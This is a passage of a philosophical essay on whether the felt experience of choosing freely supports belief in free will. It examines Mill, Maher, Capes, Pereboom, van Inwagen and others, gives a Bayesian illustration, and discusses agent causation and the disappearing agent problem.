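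Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz used a similar example directly against Descartes in 1710. A magnetic needle that enjoyed turning north would think that it turned independently of any other cause, because it could not perceive the magnetic matter moving it. He argued that people cannot sense their independence, because many of the causes that incline them are too slight to notice. People seldom know why they stepped out of a door with the right foot first. Leibniz rejected Descartes's proof of free will but still believed in free will. He held that reasons incline the will without making its choice absolutely necessary.

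These examples show that a being could feel free while hidden causes determined everything it did. Self-consciousness therefore cannot prove that we are free, because a proof would have to rule out this possibility. Philosophers still dispute whether the feeling of freedom could nevertheless count as some evidence.

The Jesuit philosopher Michael Maher disagrees with Spinoza about the basis of the conviction of freedom. In *Psychology*, he argues that it rests on positive knowledge that he himself is causing his decision, not on ignorance of other causes. He says he can tell the difference because he has also experienced activity that was not free, as when unwelcome ideas forced themselves on him or he wavered passively between impulses. He says this contrast helps him understand free activity. Someone who was always hungry would lack such a contrast and so have a poor idea of hunger.

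This is a good reply to the stone example, since the stone has never experienced such a contrast, but we can easily add one to the weathervane example. Suppose the wind sometimes turns the vane without giving it any desire to turn. The vane could then accurately distinguish the turns it wanted from those it didn't, but it would still be wrong to think it caused the wanted turns independently of the wind. Likewise, Maher may be right that he can distinguish deliberate thought from drifting, but both could be determined.

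### Mill's reply to Hamilton

In Britain the dispute reached its height over the work of Sir William Hamilton, a Scottish philosopher who admired Reid. Hamilton thought that nobody can conceive of either an uncaused choice or a chain of causes with no beginning. Since both sides faced something inconceivable, he settled on freedom because he took consciousness as evidence for it, whether directly or through people's sense of duty. John Stuart Mill replied in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865).

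Mill first argues that no one can be conscious of free will. To be conscious of it, a person would have to be conscious, before deciding, that she is able to decide either way. But he holds that people are conscious only of what they are doing or feeling, and that "consciousness is not prophetic". They know that they can do something only because they have done it, or something like it, before. This knowledge becomes so familiar that they mistake it for consciousness, but it is only as reliable as the experience it is based on.

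Mill's second argument is that when people think they could have acted differently, they always imagine a change in something that came before the act. They imagine that they had known something they did not know, or had wanted something more or less than they did. In his example, a man who decides not to commit murder may say that he could have done it, but according to Mill he is conscious only that he could have done it if his desire to kill had been stronger than his horror of killing.

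Mill expected the objection that people often act against their preferences. He agreed that he often chose one thing when he would have preferred another "in itself", apart from its consequences or the moral law it broke. But he thought it confused to describe this as conscience defeating desire, "as if conscience itself were not a desire". The Spectator quoted this passage in its June 1865 review of the book.

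Maher's best case against this is a long struggle with temptation. Someone repeatedly pushes away an angry thought that keeps returning, and is convinced at every moment that he could give in. Maher cannot believe that giving in was never possible. He also objects to the claim that the strongest motive always wins. If "strongest" means whichever motive wins, the claim is trivial, and if it means the most pleasant, he thinks experience refutes it.

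Maher is right that if the outcome alone measured a motive's strength, no experience could count against Mill. But his description of the struggle helps Mill more than he realises. He says that the temptation would take over if he stopped making an effort. A determinist can accept that, because it is another conditional claim. For his experience to count against Mill, Maher would have to be aware that his effort could have stopped with everything before that moment exactly the same.

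Mill's claim about imagination is also too strong. A shopper who takes the left of two identical tins can easily imagine taking the other without imagining that she wanted it more. Mill could answer that something must have been different, perhaps one of Leibniz's unnoticed influences, but he would then be relying on determinism rather than on what she imagines. The undergraduates whom Nahmias and colleagues surveyed did not all agree with him either. But this doesn't show that Hamilton was right, because the shopper's mental picture leaves out most of what came before her choice, so she hasn't imagined choosing differently with all of it unchanged.

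In *Time and Free Will* (1889), Henri Bergson held that each person has "immediate knowledge" of his own free spontaneity, whether or not it is accurate. But he rejected the picture, which he thought both sides shared, of a deliberating person standing at a fork between two ready-made paths. He argued that people draw the fork afterwards, and that they change while they deliberate, so the options do not stay fixed. On his view, someone could be aware of acting freely without being aware of a power to choose otherwise. This avoids Mill's objections but gives up the claim that Hamilton was defending.

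### Is awareness of an ability impossible or only fallible?

Mill's first argument would rule out direct awareness of any ability, even the ability to move a leg. David Hume had argued for this conclusion in 1748. He claimed that a man suddenly paralysed in the leg, when he tries to move it, is as conscious of a power over it as a healthy man is. But the paralysed man has no such power, and Hume held that consciousness never deceives. He concluded that neither man is conscious of a power, and that people learn only from experience what their wills can do.

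The conclusion doesn't follow if awareness can be fallible. People see real apples even though a hallucinated apple can look just like a real one. In the same way, the healthy man might be aware of a power that the paralysed man only seems to have.

Mill's remark about prophecy does not settle the question either, because a woman's ability to raise her arm is a fact about her now, even if whether she will raise it is a fact about the future. He was probably right that people learn what they can do by trying, but practice could still give them a direct sense of it, just as practised readers recognise words at a glance. As Mill insisted, this sense would be trustworthy only as far as experience confirmed it.

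Some convictions about what we can do seem to go beyond what we have learned from past trials. Henry Sidgwick, whom Maher quotes, found it impossible not to think that he could now choose what he saw as right, "however uniformly" he had given in to such temptations before. Mill might answer that Sidgwick had resisted other, sufficiently similar temptations. But on Mill's account a perfect record of giving in ought to weaken the conviction, and Sidgwick reported that it did not. Sidgwick did not treat this as proof of free will, and in *Methods of Ethics* he declined to say whether the will is free because he found arguments on both sides.

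So direct awareness of an ability is probably possible. The difficulty is with the ability libertarians need, which is the ability to have chosen differently with everything the same. Someone who wrongly feels able to stand up finds out when she tries, but nobody can test this other ability in a similar way. Suppose the donor who chose the chestnut goes back the next day and gives to the elm. She has shown that she can give to the elm, but she now remembers yesterday's gift and has had another day to think. Nothing she does later can show whether she could have chosen the elm the first time, so if her sense of that power were false, no failure would correct it.

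Maher tried to avoid this difficulty by claiming less. He agreed with Mill that people know from past experience that they can move their limbs. He said that even his belief that he could choose a second from now was an inference. He claimed only to be conscious that he was choosing freely "now in the moment of consent or refusal". This is no longer a prediction, but by "freely" Maher meant that the opposite choice was in his power, so he was still claiming to be aware of the ability that nobody can test.

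He also asked whether, if he were free, he could feel it any more clearly than he does. But the weathervane example suggests that the feeling might be just as clear if hidden causes had settled his choice. A libertarian can reply that a perfect hallucination of an apple would be just as clear as seeing one, yet people still see apples, because real apples cause their experiences. Perhaps some people have an undetermined power that causes their sense of having it. Neither Schopenhauer's account of self-consciousness nor Mill's rules this out.

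But someone would have to show that the power exists and that the feeling depends on it, and introspection cannot show either. People who see an apple can at least touch it or ask someone else to look. So even if some people are aware of a power to choose otherwise, they could not use that awareness alone to give the Norwegian Society its proof. Reid's position is less vulnerable to this objection than Descartes's, because Reid claimed that people naturally believe in the power, not that he was conscious of it. He also held that anyone who thinks nature has deceived them must show that it has.

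## Does the feeling of freedom give any reason to believe in free will?

Evidence can fall well short of proof and still be a reason to believe something. If a witness saw the suspect near the house on the night of a burglary, she hasn't proved that he did it, but the police should take her seriously. Many libertarians claim only this much for the experience of choosing. Deery (2015), in *The Fall From Eden*, reconstructs their argument in order to reject it, and Capes quotes his version, which runs roughly as follows:

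1. Our experience of freedom is accurate, unless something shows otherwise.
2. Our experience of freedom has libertarian content.
3. If it has libertarian content, it is accurate only if libertarianism is true.
4. So libertarianism is true, unless something shows otherwise.

An experience has libertarian content if it presents the chooser as able to do otherwise given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Deery attributes the argument to Campbell, Reid, O'Connor and the English philosopher Richard Swinburne. Neither the surveys nor the philosophers' descriptions of their own choices settled whether step 2 is true, so this section assumes for now that it is. The argument then depends on whether people should trust the experience and whether an accurate experience of this kind would show that libertarianism is true.

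### Trusting how things seem

Swinburne supports step 1 with his principle of credulity, which is that if something seems to a person to be so, it probably is so, unless she has evidence against it. In 1995 O'Connor applied the same thought to choosing. Earlier causes did not seem to him to necessitate his choices, and he held that people are usually right about their own experience. Kissel (2019), in *On Libertarianism as an Explanatory Hypothesis*, sums up the reasoning by saying that we appear free, so we probably are.

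The main reason for accepting the principle is that life without it is hard to imagine. Faul (2025), in *The Epistemic Relevance of the Experience of Libertarian Agency*, argues that anyone who rejects it will end up a sceptic about the whole external world. A woman who doubts that there is a tree in front of her can touch it, but then she is relying on how it feels. Faul adds that the principle covers every kind of experience. Someone who trusts her eyes but not her experience of choosing therefore has to explain what is wrong with that experience.

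She could do this in two ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that things are not as they seem. In Faul's example, the woman learns that scientists have projected a hologram of a tree to fool her. An undercutting defeater removes the support that evidence gave a conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. Suppose she learns that her brain turns the light from lamp posts into experiences of trees. There may still be a tree in front of her, but her experience of one no longer gives her much reason to think so.

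Faul finds neither a rebutting nor an undercutting defeater for the experience of freedom. Physicists and philosophers have not settled whether determinism is true, so determinism cannot rebut the experience. In Faul's view, an undercutting defeater would have to show that introspection is unreliable in general, and nobody has shown that. But a belief can be undercut without showing so much. In the lamp-post story, the woman's eyesight is reliable for everything except trees, yet her belief in this tree is still undercut. Introspection could likewise be reliable about pains and moods but unable to detect whether a choice was undetermined.

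Kissel, who is not a libertarian, thinks a bare appeal to appearances fails for another reason. If intelligent people who have thought hard about the matter call the experience an illusion, he says, their disagreement is itself a defeater. Such disagreement is old. Descartes told his critic Pierre Gassendi that Gassendi denied free will only because he had failed to have the right experience, and similar exchanges have continued since. Kissel's inference seems too quick, because some intelligent philosophers have also denied that there is an external world, and that is no reason to stop believing in trees. Disagreement does matter more here, though, because the two sides have no object they can both examine to settle the question.

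### What an accurate experience would leave open

Capes accepts a version of step 1 but rejects step 3. Even if the donor really could have given to the elm with everything up to that moment the same, it doesn't follow that free will requires this power, just as a car's having four-wheel drive doesn't show that cars need it to move.

Capes argues that no experience could present free will as requiring indeterminism, so people have to analyse the concept and weigh arguments to find out whether it does. Faul likewise defends only the claim that people can choose between alternatives and are the sources of their actions. Deery also rejects step 3, but argues instead that an experience with libertarian content might have a second content that is accurate in a determined world.

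Capes thinks the feeling of freedom gives some support to the claim that people have free will, but none to the claim that free will requires indeterminism. He compares the belief that one chose freely to his belief that he is typing a sentence. He could be wrong that he is typing, but his experience of typing surely helps justify the belief. Likewise, he argues, when it seems to someone that a choice is at least partly up to her and that she could have chosen differently, she has some reason to believe that she chose freely.

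Capes does not claim that the feeling of freedom lets people know they have free will. Someone could accept his view and still conclude, after weighing everything, that nobody has free will. The feeling also supports belief in free will only for the choices it accompanies. When Capes's toddler is about to run in front of a bus, for example, letting him go does not seem to Capes to be an option.

Capes argues that the feeling can support free will as libertarians understand it, even if it doesn't present the choice as undetermined. He borrows a comparison from Bayne. An apple must have a certain genetic structure, which nobody can see, yet seeing what looks like an apple on the table is a good reason to believe that there is one.

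Looking like an apple is good evidence of being an apple because people know that things that look like apples nearly always have apple genes. Nobody has a comparable record for choices. If free will requires indeterminism, the feeling of freedom could be equally strong evidence for it only if choices that feel free are usually undetermined, which the two sides dispute. Compatibilists have an easier case to make because they need only a connection between feeling free and ordinary abilities such as weighing reasons and acting on them.

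### The hypnotist, the hidden causes and the Martians

In 1958, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel described a timid man in a hypnotist's audience who gets up to make a speech. The man sincerely reports that he feels completely free in choosing to do so, but his choice could be the result of instructions the hypnotist gave him earlier. So a person can feel free when something else has determined his choice.

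Keith Lehrer replied in 1960 that a person's evidence can be good even if it might mislead her. If the possibility of error made evidence worthless, nobody could rely on sight or hearing, since those can also mislead. Lehrer also argued that people can know by introspection that they have free will, which is a stronger claim than Capes makes, but his reply to Hempel doesn't depend on it.

Capes adds that Hempel's speaker is in an unusual position because he is sitting in a hypnotist's audience and can easily work out that the hypnotist probably produced his feeling of freedom. This gives him an undercutting defeater, which the donor lacks because she has no reason to suspect that anyone hypnotised her.

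Derk Pereboom, a leading free will sceptic, put the objection more carefully in 2004. Drawing on Spinoza, he observed that desires and decisions have neural or subconscious causes people are unaware of. If these causes determined people's decisions, and people were ignorant of enough of them, the experience that leads them to believe in libertarian free will "would be just as it is". He concluded that this experience is not very impressive evidence for such freedom.

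Capes replies that ignorance of causes probably isn't the whole explanation for the belief in free will, because people who stayed just as ignorant but lost the feeling of freedom would probably believe in free will less. He also argues that only good evidence for determinism would defeat the support that the feeling gives, and he knows of none. Alfred Mele made a similar point on behalf of compatibilists in 1995, when he wrote that reasonable people don't let hypotheses with little or no evidence stop them from believing what their experience suggests.

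Capes's reply to Pereboom confuses the two kinds of defeater. Evidence for determinism would be a rebutting defeater for anyone who thinks free will requires indeterminism, but an undercutting defeater doesn't require such evidence. If a woman learns that her thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, she loses her reason to believe that the room is at 20 degrees, though she has learned nothing about the room's temperature. Pereboom claims that we would feel free whether or not determinism were true. If he is right, the feeling of freedom is no evidence against determinism, even though the evidence for determinism is weak.

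His claim also differs from ordinary scepticism about the senses. Few people take seriously the possibility that an evil demon produces everything they see, but many scientists and philosophers think a person's own brain may well determine her choices. Lehrer is right that far-fetched possibilities don't undermine good evidence, but a hypothesis like this one has to be weighed against its rivals.

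Peter van Inwagen gives his version of the objection in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, using a far-fetched case in which Martians implant a tiny device in every newborn's brain. Whenever the person has to make a decision, the device causes her to decide as a table of instructions requires, and the Martians wrote the table before she was conceived. Van Inwagen argues that if people could find out by introspection that they have free will, they could also find out in the same way that they have no Martian devices in their heads, which they obviously can't.

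Van Inwagen was attacking the claim that introspection can settle whether people have free will. Capes defends only the claim that introspection gives some support for believing in free will, so he restates van Inwagen's argument as an objection to this weaker claim. The restated argument is that if the feeling of freedom supported belief in free will, it would also support the belief that there are no Martian devices, which it doesn't.

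Jean-Baptiste Guillon replied to van Inwagen in 2014 that sceptics about perception argue in the same way. They say that if a man could tell by looking that there is a tree outside, he could also tell by looking that he is not a brain in a vat being fed images of trees by a computer. Guillon thinks any answer to these sceptics will also answer the Martian argument. Van Inwagen's own case for free will is that people are morally responsible and could not be so without it. Guillon thinks the Martian argument is inconsistent with this case, because reflecting on morality is no better than introspection at detecting Martian devices.

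To show how far the restated objection would reach, Capes imagines a device that instead produces people's thoughts and movements directly. Their own beliefs and desires have no effects, so nobody with a device ever does anything. The experience of typing can't show that there is no such device either, so by the same reasoning it would give Capes no reason to believe that he is typing. He finds this hard to accept, and suggests that the objection rests on the mistaken assumption that evidence for a claim is also evidence for everything the claim entails.

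In an example Fred Dretske introduced in 1970, a visitor to a zoo sees a black-and-white striped animal that looks like a zebra, so she has evidence that it is one. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted with stripes. But its appearance is no evidence that it is not a painted mule, because a well-painted mule would look the same. Capes concludes that the feeling of freedom can likewise be evidence of free will without being evidence against Martian devices.

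The assumption that evidence for a claim also supports whatever the claim entails is mistaken, independently of the zebra example. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a university course handout, includes a short argument against it, which a wet lawn can illustrate. Seeing that the lawn is wet raises the probability of the combined claim that the lawn is wet and the moon is hollow, because it confirms the first half. The combined claim entails that the moon is hollow. If the assumption were true, seeing the wet lawn would therefore be evidence that the moon is hollow, and by the same reasoning any evidence would support any claim.

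Capes's reply therefore succeeds against the Martian objection as he states it. But the zoo visitor's confidence that she is not looking at a painted mule comes from what she already knew about zoos, not from the animal's stripes. If this zoo were known to display painted mules half the time, the stripes would leave her undecided.

### How much the feeling can support: an illustration

A small calculation with Bayes's rule helps show what the feeling of freedom can and can't support. The rule is a way to update confidence in several hypotheses after getting new evidence. A person multiplies her earlier confidence in each hypothesis by the chance of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

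Suppose the donor considers three accounts of her gift to the chestnut charity. In the first, her choice was undetermined. In the second, it was determined through her reasoning about the two charities. In the third, her behaviour bypassed her reasoning, so she would have pressed the same button whatever she thought about trees. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

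| Hypothesis | Confidence before | Chance of the feeling if true | Product | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetermined choice | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | about 0.46 |
| Choice determined through her own reasoning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | about 0.46 |
| Behaviour that bypassed her reasoning | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | about 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.78, and dividing each by 0.78 gives the last column. The feeling is evidence against bypassing, whose probability drops from 0.2 to about 0.08. The other two hypotheses started out equally probable and remain so, because the feeling doesn't favor either one.

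The feeling does not change the ratio of the donor's confidence in the two hypotheses, because it is equally likely on both. If she had begun with three times as much confidence in undetermined choice as in determined reasoning, instead of 0.4 in each, she would have ended with three times as much. Having the feeling again, even every day for the rest of her life, would not change the ratio either if it is equally likely on both hypotheses each time.

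How much this supports free will depends on what free will requires. If the donor is a compatibilist, she can count her choice as free under either of the first two hypotheses, so her confidence that she chose freely rises from 0.8 to about 0.92. If she is an incompatibilist, she can count it as free only under the first, and her confidence rises from 0.4 to about 0.46. Capes is therefore right that the feeling can give a libertarian some support for believing in free will. But that support comes entirely from the evidence against bypassing, which supports determinism just as much.

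Mele's point about unsupported hypotheses also helps the compatibilists he had in mind more than it helps libertarians. For a compatibilist, the hypotheses that would rule out free will are mostly ones like bypassing, which have little evidence for them and make the feeling of freedom less likely. For a libertarian, determined reasoning would also rule out free will, and it predicts the feeling as well as her own hypothesis does.

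The 0.3 needs support because every change in the table depends on it. In anarchic hand syndrome, a person's hand may reach for someone else's glass of water without the person feeling in control of it. Cases like this suggest that the feeling tends to be missing when behaviour bypasses a person's reasoning. But they are rare, involve illness, and aren't direct evidence about healthy people choosing between charities. If experiments showed that people feel just as free when their reasoning has no effect on what they do, the 0.3 would have to become 0.9, and the feeling would then give the donor no evidence about any of the three.

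### White's objection to trusting appearances by default

The same arithmetic raises a problem for step 1. Phenomenal conservatism is the view that appearances justify belief by default. When it concerns perception, it is called dogmatism. According to dogmatism, a man who seems to see a hand and has no reason to suspect a trick is justified in believing that there is a hand, even if he has no prior reason to rule out tricks. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that he does need a prior reason to rule them out.

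White asks us to compare a real hand with a fake one, such as a perfect plastic replica. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the hand is fake, it is almost certain to look like a hand. Before the man looked, it was far from certain that he would see something like a hand.
2. So when he sees what looks like a hand, he should become slightly more confident that there is a fake hand, and slightly less confident that there isn't.
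3. If there is a real hand there, it isn't a fake one. So he can't be more confident that it is real than that it isn't fake.
4. Therefore his confidence, after looking, that it is a real hand must be lower than his confidence was, before looking, that it isn't a fake.

In symbols, with F for "it looks like a hand":

P(real hand | F) ≤ P(not fake | F) < P(not fake)

The last figure limits how confident someone can become, just by looking, that a hand is real. In ordinary life the limit is so high that nobody notices it, because people have excellent reasons to think that plastic hands are rare. White argues that people need those reasons and can't get them from the appearance of a hand, which counts slightly against the claim that plastic hands are rare.

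The same reasoning gives a less comfortable result for the Martian devices than the one Capes drew from the zebra. Suppose that the donor's 0.2 for bypassing includes 0.01 for Martian devices that always produce a feeling of freedom. The total chance of the feeling is still 0.78, so when she has it, her confidence in the devices rises from 0.01 to about 0.013, even though her confidence in bypassing as a whole falls. The feeling is therefore very slight evidence for the devices, rather than neutral. This is not a problem for the donor, because she has good independent reasons to think there are no such Martians.

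Determinism is a harder case for a libertarian. On her view, a donor whose own reasoning determined her gift was not free, yet would probably have felt free. Determined reasoning therefore has the same role here as the fake hand. Before the donor considered her feeling of freedom, her confidence that her choice was not determined in this way was 0.6. Afterwards it is about 0.54, and her confidence that she chose freely is about 0.46. Even if the feeling ruled out bypassing completely, her confidence that she chose freely would rise only to 0.5. To be more confident than this, a libertarian needs a reason to doubt determinism that doesn't come from the feeling.

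Some defenders of phenomenal conservatism answer White by proposing changes to the rules of probability. Nico Silins accepts the calculation but denies that it refutes the view. He argues that a person may need independent justification for ruling out a fake, even if that justification is not part of what makes her experience a reason for belief. Similarly, anyone who sees a hand is also justified in believing that she herself exists, but her existence is not part of her reason for believing the hand is there.

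Moretti, in *The Bayesian Objection*, finds this answer demanding because its defenders would have to show that people have default justification for rejecting every conceivable error. For a libertarian, those errors would include determinism. The claim that everyone is entitled to assume that their own reasoning doesn't determine their choices needs more defense than the claim that everyone is entitled to assume that they exist.

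Moretti himself answers that White represents the evidence wrongly. White's calculation starts from the man's belief that it looks as if there is a hand, which is a belief about his own mind. According to phenomenal conservatives, the experience itself justifies him, and the experience presents a hand. Moretti finds it implausible that an experience presenting a real hand should make a fake one more likely.

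Even if Moretti is right about hands, his answer does little to help someone who argues from the feeling of freedom. He agrees with White that a man who has the experience, and also believes he is having it, should become less confident that the hand isn't fake. A philosopher who offers her feeling of freedom as evidence has plainly noticed that she has it, so White's calculation applies to her. It also applies to other people's reports of feeling free, because those reports express beliefs about experience.

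### What would break the tie

To argue from the feeling to undetermined choice, a defender needs a reason to think the feeling would be less likely if people's reasoning determined their choices. If the chance in the second row of the table were 0.45 instead of 0.9, the donor's confidence would become 0.6 for undetermined choice, 0.3 for determined reasoning and 0.1 for bypassing. The feeling would then be evidence against determinism, though not overwhelming.

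The simplest way to justify a lower figure is to assume that people would notice any process that determined their choices. *Experience and Free Will* (Arıkan, 2016), following Gregg Caruso, identifies this as a hidden assumption of arguments from introspection. If it were true, not noticing such a process would be good evidence against one. But the assumption is very hard to defend, because people cannot observe what their neurons are doing through introspection. Arıkan points out that even breathing does not feel determined by earlier events.

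Kissel's more ambitious proposal is to treat the feeling of freedom as something to explain and ask which theory explains it best. He lists ten things that need explaining, including the experience of being active, of controlling one's choices, of having several options and of choosing in the light of reasons that do not force the choice. He argues that the simplest explanation of all ten combines agent-causal libertarianism with the idea that people perceive their own choosing. On this view, choices seem free because they are free, just as a tree seems to be there because it is there.

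Kissel thinks the rival accounts explain much less of the experience. Calling it an illusion, or consistent with determinism, doesn't explain why anyone has it. Shaun Nichols explains why people might believe that nothing determines their choices, but Kissel objects that this doesn't explain why choosing feels that way, or why people also feel active and in control. Richard Holton has suggested that unconscious processes determine choices but conscious beliefs and desires do not, so people are correct when they experience their beliefs and desires as leaving the choice open. Kissel thinks this is promising but explains only part of the list.

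This is a serious challenge to the second 0.9 in the table. Compatibilists need to explain why determined choosers would feel as people do, not simply stipulate that they would. But Kissel's explanation also has a gap. He supports the idea that people perceive their choosing with psychological models of the sense of agency. On one of these, the comparator model, people feel that they are acting when a movement's results match what their motor plan predicted. The match would be the same whether or not anything had determined the plan. So this model might explain how people perceive that they are acting, but not how they could perceive that their choice was undetermined.

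Kissel concedes that a libertarian theory of free will must explain the feeling of freedom better than a rival theory of free will that uses the same account of how the feeling arises, and better than that account does alone. Otherwise the evidence supports only the account of the feeling. He also allows that the process that produces the feeling might be causally unconnected to the process that produces the choice.

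Independent evidence about the brain could help in a different way. Suppose neuroscientists found that some choices were undetermined and others were not, and that people tended to feel free only when making the undetermined ones. The feeling would then be evidence that a choice was undetermined. Nobody has found anything like this. Capes cites Christopher Franklin's view that current observations of the brain fit well with what libertarianism requires, but those observations favour libertarianism only if they fit rival views less well.

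Faul goes further, holding that because the arguments for and against determinism balance, the experience of being able to choose either way is decisive for now. That follows only if the experience supports one side more than the other. In the illustration, undetermined choice and determined reasoning also start in balance, and they stay there because the experience supports both equally. Faul's conclusion therefore depends on a difference in support that a defender has yet to establish.

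O'Connor, whose description of choosing appears so often in this debate, has since looked elsewhere. O'Connor (2019), in *How Do We Know That We Are Free?*, points out that anyone who rests belief in free will on experience has to make four empirical assumptions:

- People in all cultures have the experience of freedom.
- The belief in freedom comes from the experience, and not the other way round.
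- Deliberate choices reliably produce the experience or contain it.
- People infer that others are free because they assume that others have similar experiences.

He doesn't think anyone has refuted these assumptions, but he considers them much less secure than the corresponding assumptions about the senses. He prefers to say that people are justified in believing in freedom before they consult their experience of choosing, much as they are justified in expecting nature to follow regular patterns before they investigate it. New evidence could still show them wrong.

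O'Connor's argument concerns the first column of the illustration rather than the second. But a compatibilist can also start out confident that people are free. To become confident that choices are undetermined, the donor also needs an argument that free will requires them to be. By O'Connor's reasoning about how confidence combines, a donor who is 90 percent sure that people have free will and 80 percent sure that free will requires undetermined choices can be roughly 70 percent sure that some choices are undetermined.

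Someone who is surer of free will than of incompatibilism could keep the first belief and give up the second. Van Inwagen writes that he would do so if science gave him indisputable reason to accept determinism. O'Connor thinks the right response would instead be to become less confident of both. In that situation, he would try to make do with a more modest concept of freedom, because he doubts that people could stop holding one another responsible. He allows that the experience of choosing may help to trigger the belief in freedom as children develop. The experience would then partly explain why people believe they are free, but it need not be what justifies the belief.

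## Does feeling like the source of an action count against reductive accounts of agency?

The donor's most ambitious claim was that no account given only in terms of events inside her could capture what she did. This claim could be true or false whether or not determinism is true, so the feeling of having open options is not enough to support it. The usual evidence for it is the experience of being the source of one's actions.

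### Raising a fist

Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham ask readers to imagine holding up their right hand and closing it into a fist. A person who does this sees and feels her hand move, but she also experiences the movement as her own action. The three philosophers contrast this with two experiences she does not have, either of which would be strange and alienating. In one, she notices a wish for her hand to rise, and then it rises as if by luck. In the other, she notices the wish and then watches it cause the hand to rise, much as she might watch one billiard ball drive another. Ordinarily, she experiences herself as moving the hand, which they call the experience of self as source.

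People can feel like the source of an action without deliberating. In *Freedom and the Phenomenology of Agency*, Nida-Rümelin (2017) says they have this experience when they shift their legs during a talk, dance without a plan or react to a sudden danger on the road, but not when a thought pops into their heads. She holds that people see others as active in the same way, so a squirrel running up a tree looks as if it is doing the running.

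Bayne explains that some theorists, especially in cognitive science, think instead that acting on purpose includes experiencing one's intentions as causing one's movements. In support of their view, he imagines a world where minds and bodies never affect each other but God has arranged for them to run in step. The experience of acting would be somehow misleading there, which suggests that it normally presents our movements as having a mental cause. But Horgan's description can also explain why it would be misleading, since people in that world would not be moving their own arms.

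### From the experience to agent causation

Timothy O'Connor wrote in 1995 that his reasons do not ordinarily seem to cause him to act. It seems instead that "I produce my decision in view of those reasons". Clarke, in *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency*, examines how O'Connor and others get from such descriptions to a theory of action. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. When people act, they seem to cause what they do, and their mental states do not seem to cause it.
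2. Other things being equal, we should prefer a theory on which this experience is not wrong every time anyone acts.
3. If actions consist in mental states causing behaviour, the experience is wrong every time.
4. So there is some reason to think that agents cause their actions, and that this does not consist in events within them causing anything.

O'Connor drew this conclusion about free actions, though experience was only one of his reasons and not the main one.

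Step 2 is reasonable. Bayne distinguishes occasional errors from errors that occur even when everything is working normally. William James described a patient with a numb arm who closes his eyes and tries to raise it, unaware that someone is holding it down, and is surprised to find that it has not moved. An occasional mistake like this is no reason to distrust the experience of acting in general. But if step 3 is true, everyone who accepts a reductive account has to say that the experience is wrong even in healthy people, every time they lift a cup. They could accept this, as some philosophers accept that objects are not coloured the way they look, but they would have to explain why the error is so widespread.

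C. D. Broad objected to agent causation on the grounds that an event happens at a particular time, whereas a person has no date, so it is hard to see how a person as such could cause an event. Beckermann (2019) argues that nobody really understands what agent causation is and that there is no empirical evidence for it. He adds that if it were real, people could cause only certain tiny events in their brains this way. This is especially awkward for arguments from experience, because people seem to themselves to move their fingers, not their neurons.

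### The standard account and the missing agent

The best-known reductive account of action comes from Donald Davidson. David Velleman summarised it in 1992, in a passage that Pereboom quotes in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*. In the simple story, the donor's desire and belief cause her finger to press the button. Davidson's account adds a step in between, where the desire and belief cause an intention to press the button, and the intention causes the movement.

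Velleman objected that the person herself does nothing in the standard account, where her reasons cause an intention and the intention causes her limbs to move. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. In what Velleman called full-blooded action, she forms the intention herself, under the influence of her reasons, and then carries it out. He allowed that the standard account fits some lesser actions, such as weak-willed ones.

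In *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, Hu (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the complaint from a strong one. On the weak version, the standard account includes too little psychology. It explains neither how the donor weighs her reasons nor how her intention guides her finger to the button after starting the movement. Defenders can add an account of deliberation and of feedback loops that correct the movement as it happens. On the strong version, no such addition could help, because it would only add more events. A. I. Melden wrote in 1961 that desires can explain only "further happenings, not actions performed by agents".

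Markus Schlosser replies that proponents of the strong version offer intuition and metaphor instead of arguments. This seems fair, since defenders of reductive accounts have the opposite intuition, that a person's acting consists in the right events happening in her. The experience of being the source matters because it might provide the argument that the strong version lacks.

### A motive in the agent's role

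Velleman thought that a reductive account could restore the agent without any special kind of causation. When the donor judges between her motives for helping the chestnut and the elm, she must be distinct from those motives, but not necessarily from whatever drives the judging. He proposed that a desire to act in accordance with the best reasons drives the judging and adds its force to whichever motive has the better reasons behind it. He argued that this desire's contribution can count as the donor's because the desire does what we expect the agent to do.

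Identifying the donor with this desire may seem arbitrary, since she could dislike her habit of weighing everything up and wish she were more spontaneous. Velleman can give a good answer to this objection. If she asks herself whether to be more spontaneous, she is already looking for reasons, so the desire is motivating her even while she criticises it.

Pereboom objects that the desire to follow the best reasons cannot settle a choice between options backed by equally strong reasons. He borrows an example from Mark Balaguer in which Ralph is torn between staying in Mayberry, where he hopes to marry Robbi Anna, and moving to New York to play for the Giants. His reasons balance exactly, and he just decides to move. The desire does not favour New York over Mayberry, so it cannot have settled the choice, but intuitively Ralph did settle it.

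The objection is weaker than it looks, because Ralph has good reason to pick something rather than dither forever. The desire Velleman describes could therefore lead him to pick, and some trivial factor could determine which option he picks. Pereboom himself allows that determinists can say that exact ties are very rare and that people break them with a mental equivalent of throwing dice.

Pereboom thinks the disappearing agent is a much bigger problem for libertarians such as Robert Kane, who explain undetermined choices by the person's reasons. Suppose the donor's reasons make a gift to either charity possible, and only events cause anything. Her reasons then leave open which charity gets the money, and nothing else about her can settle it. The problem arises even if her reasons make the chestnut more likely. Clarke has replied that she settles the matter by deciding. Pereboom answers that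 her deciding makes it true that she decided, but this is not the same as controlling which decision she made.

### Not felt as caused, or felt as not caused?

Step 3 of the argument from experience depends on the gap that Horgan points out in the case of determinism. The donor does not experience her concern for chestnuts as causing her click, but it doesn't follow that she experiences her click as *not* caused by that concern.

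The donor does seem to have caused the click herself, but Clarke argues that this need not conflict with a reductive account either. When water dissolves sugar, the water causes the sugar to dissolve, and so does an event, the water's coming into contact with the sugar. Both can be true because the water's causing the effect may simply consist in the event's causing it. In the same way, the donor's causing her gift may consist in certain events in her causing it. Her experience would then be accurate and the reductive account true.

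The case of the accomplice who dropped his cigarette by accident shows that only some processes of events count as actions. But Clarke argues that each action might still consist entirely in some process of events, even if there is no general formula for which processes count.

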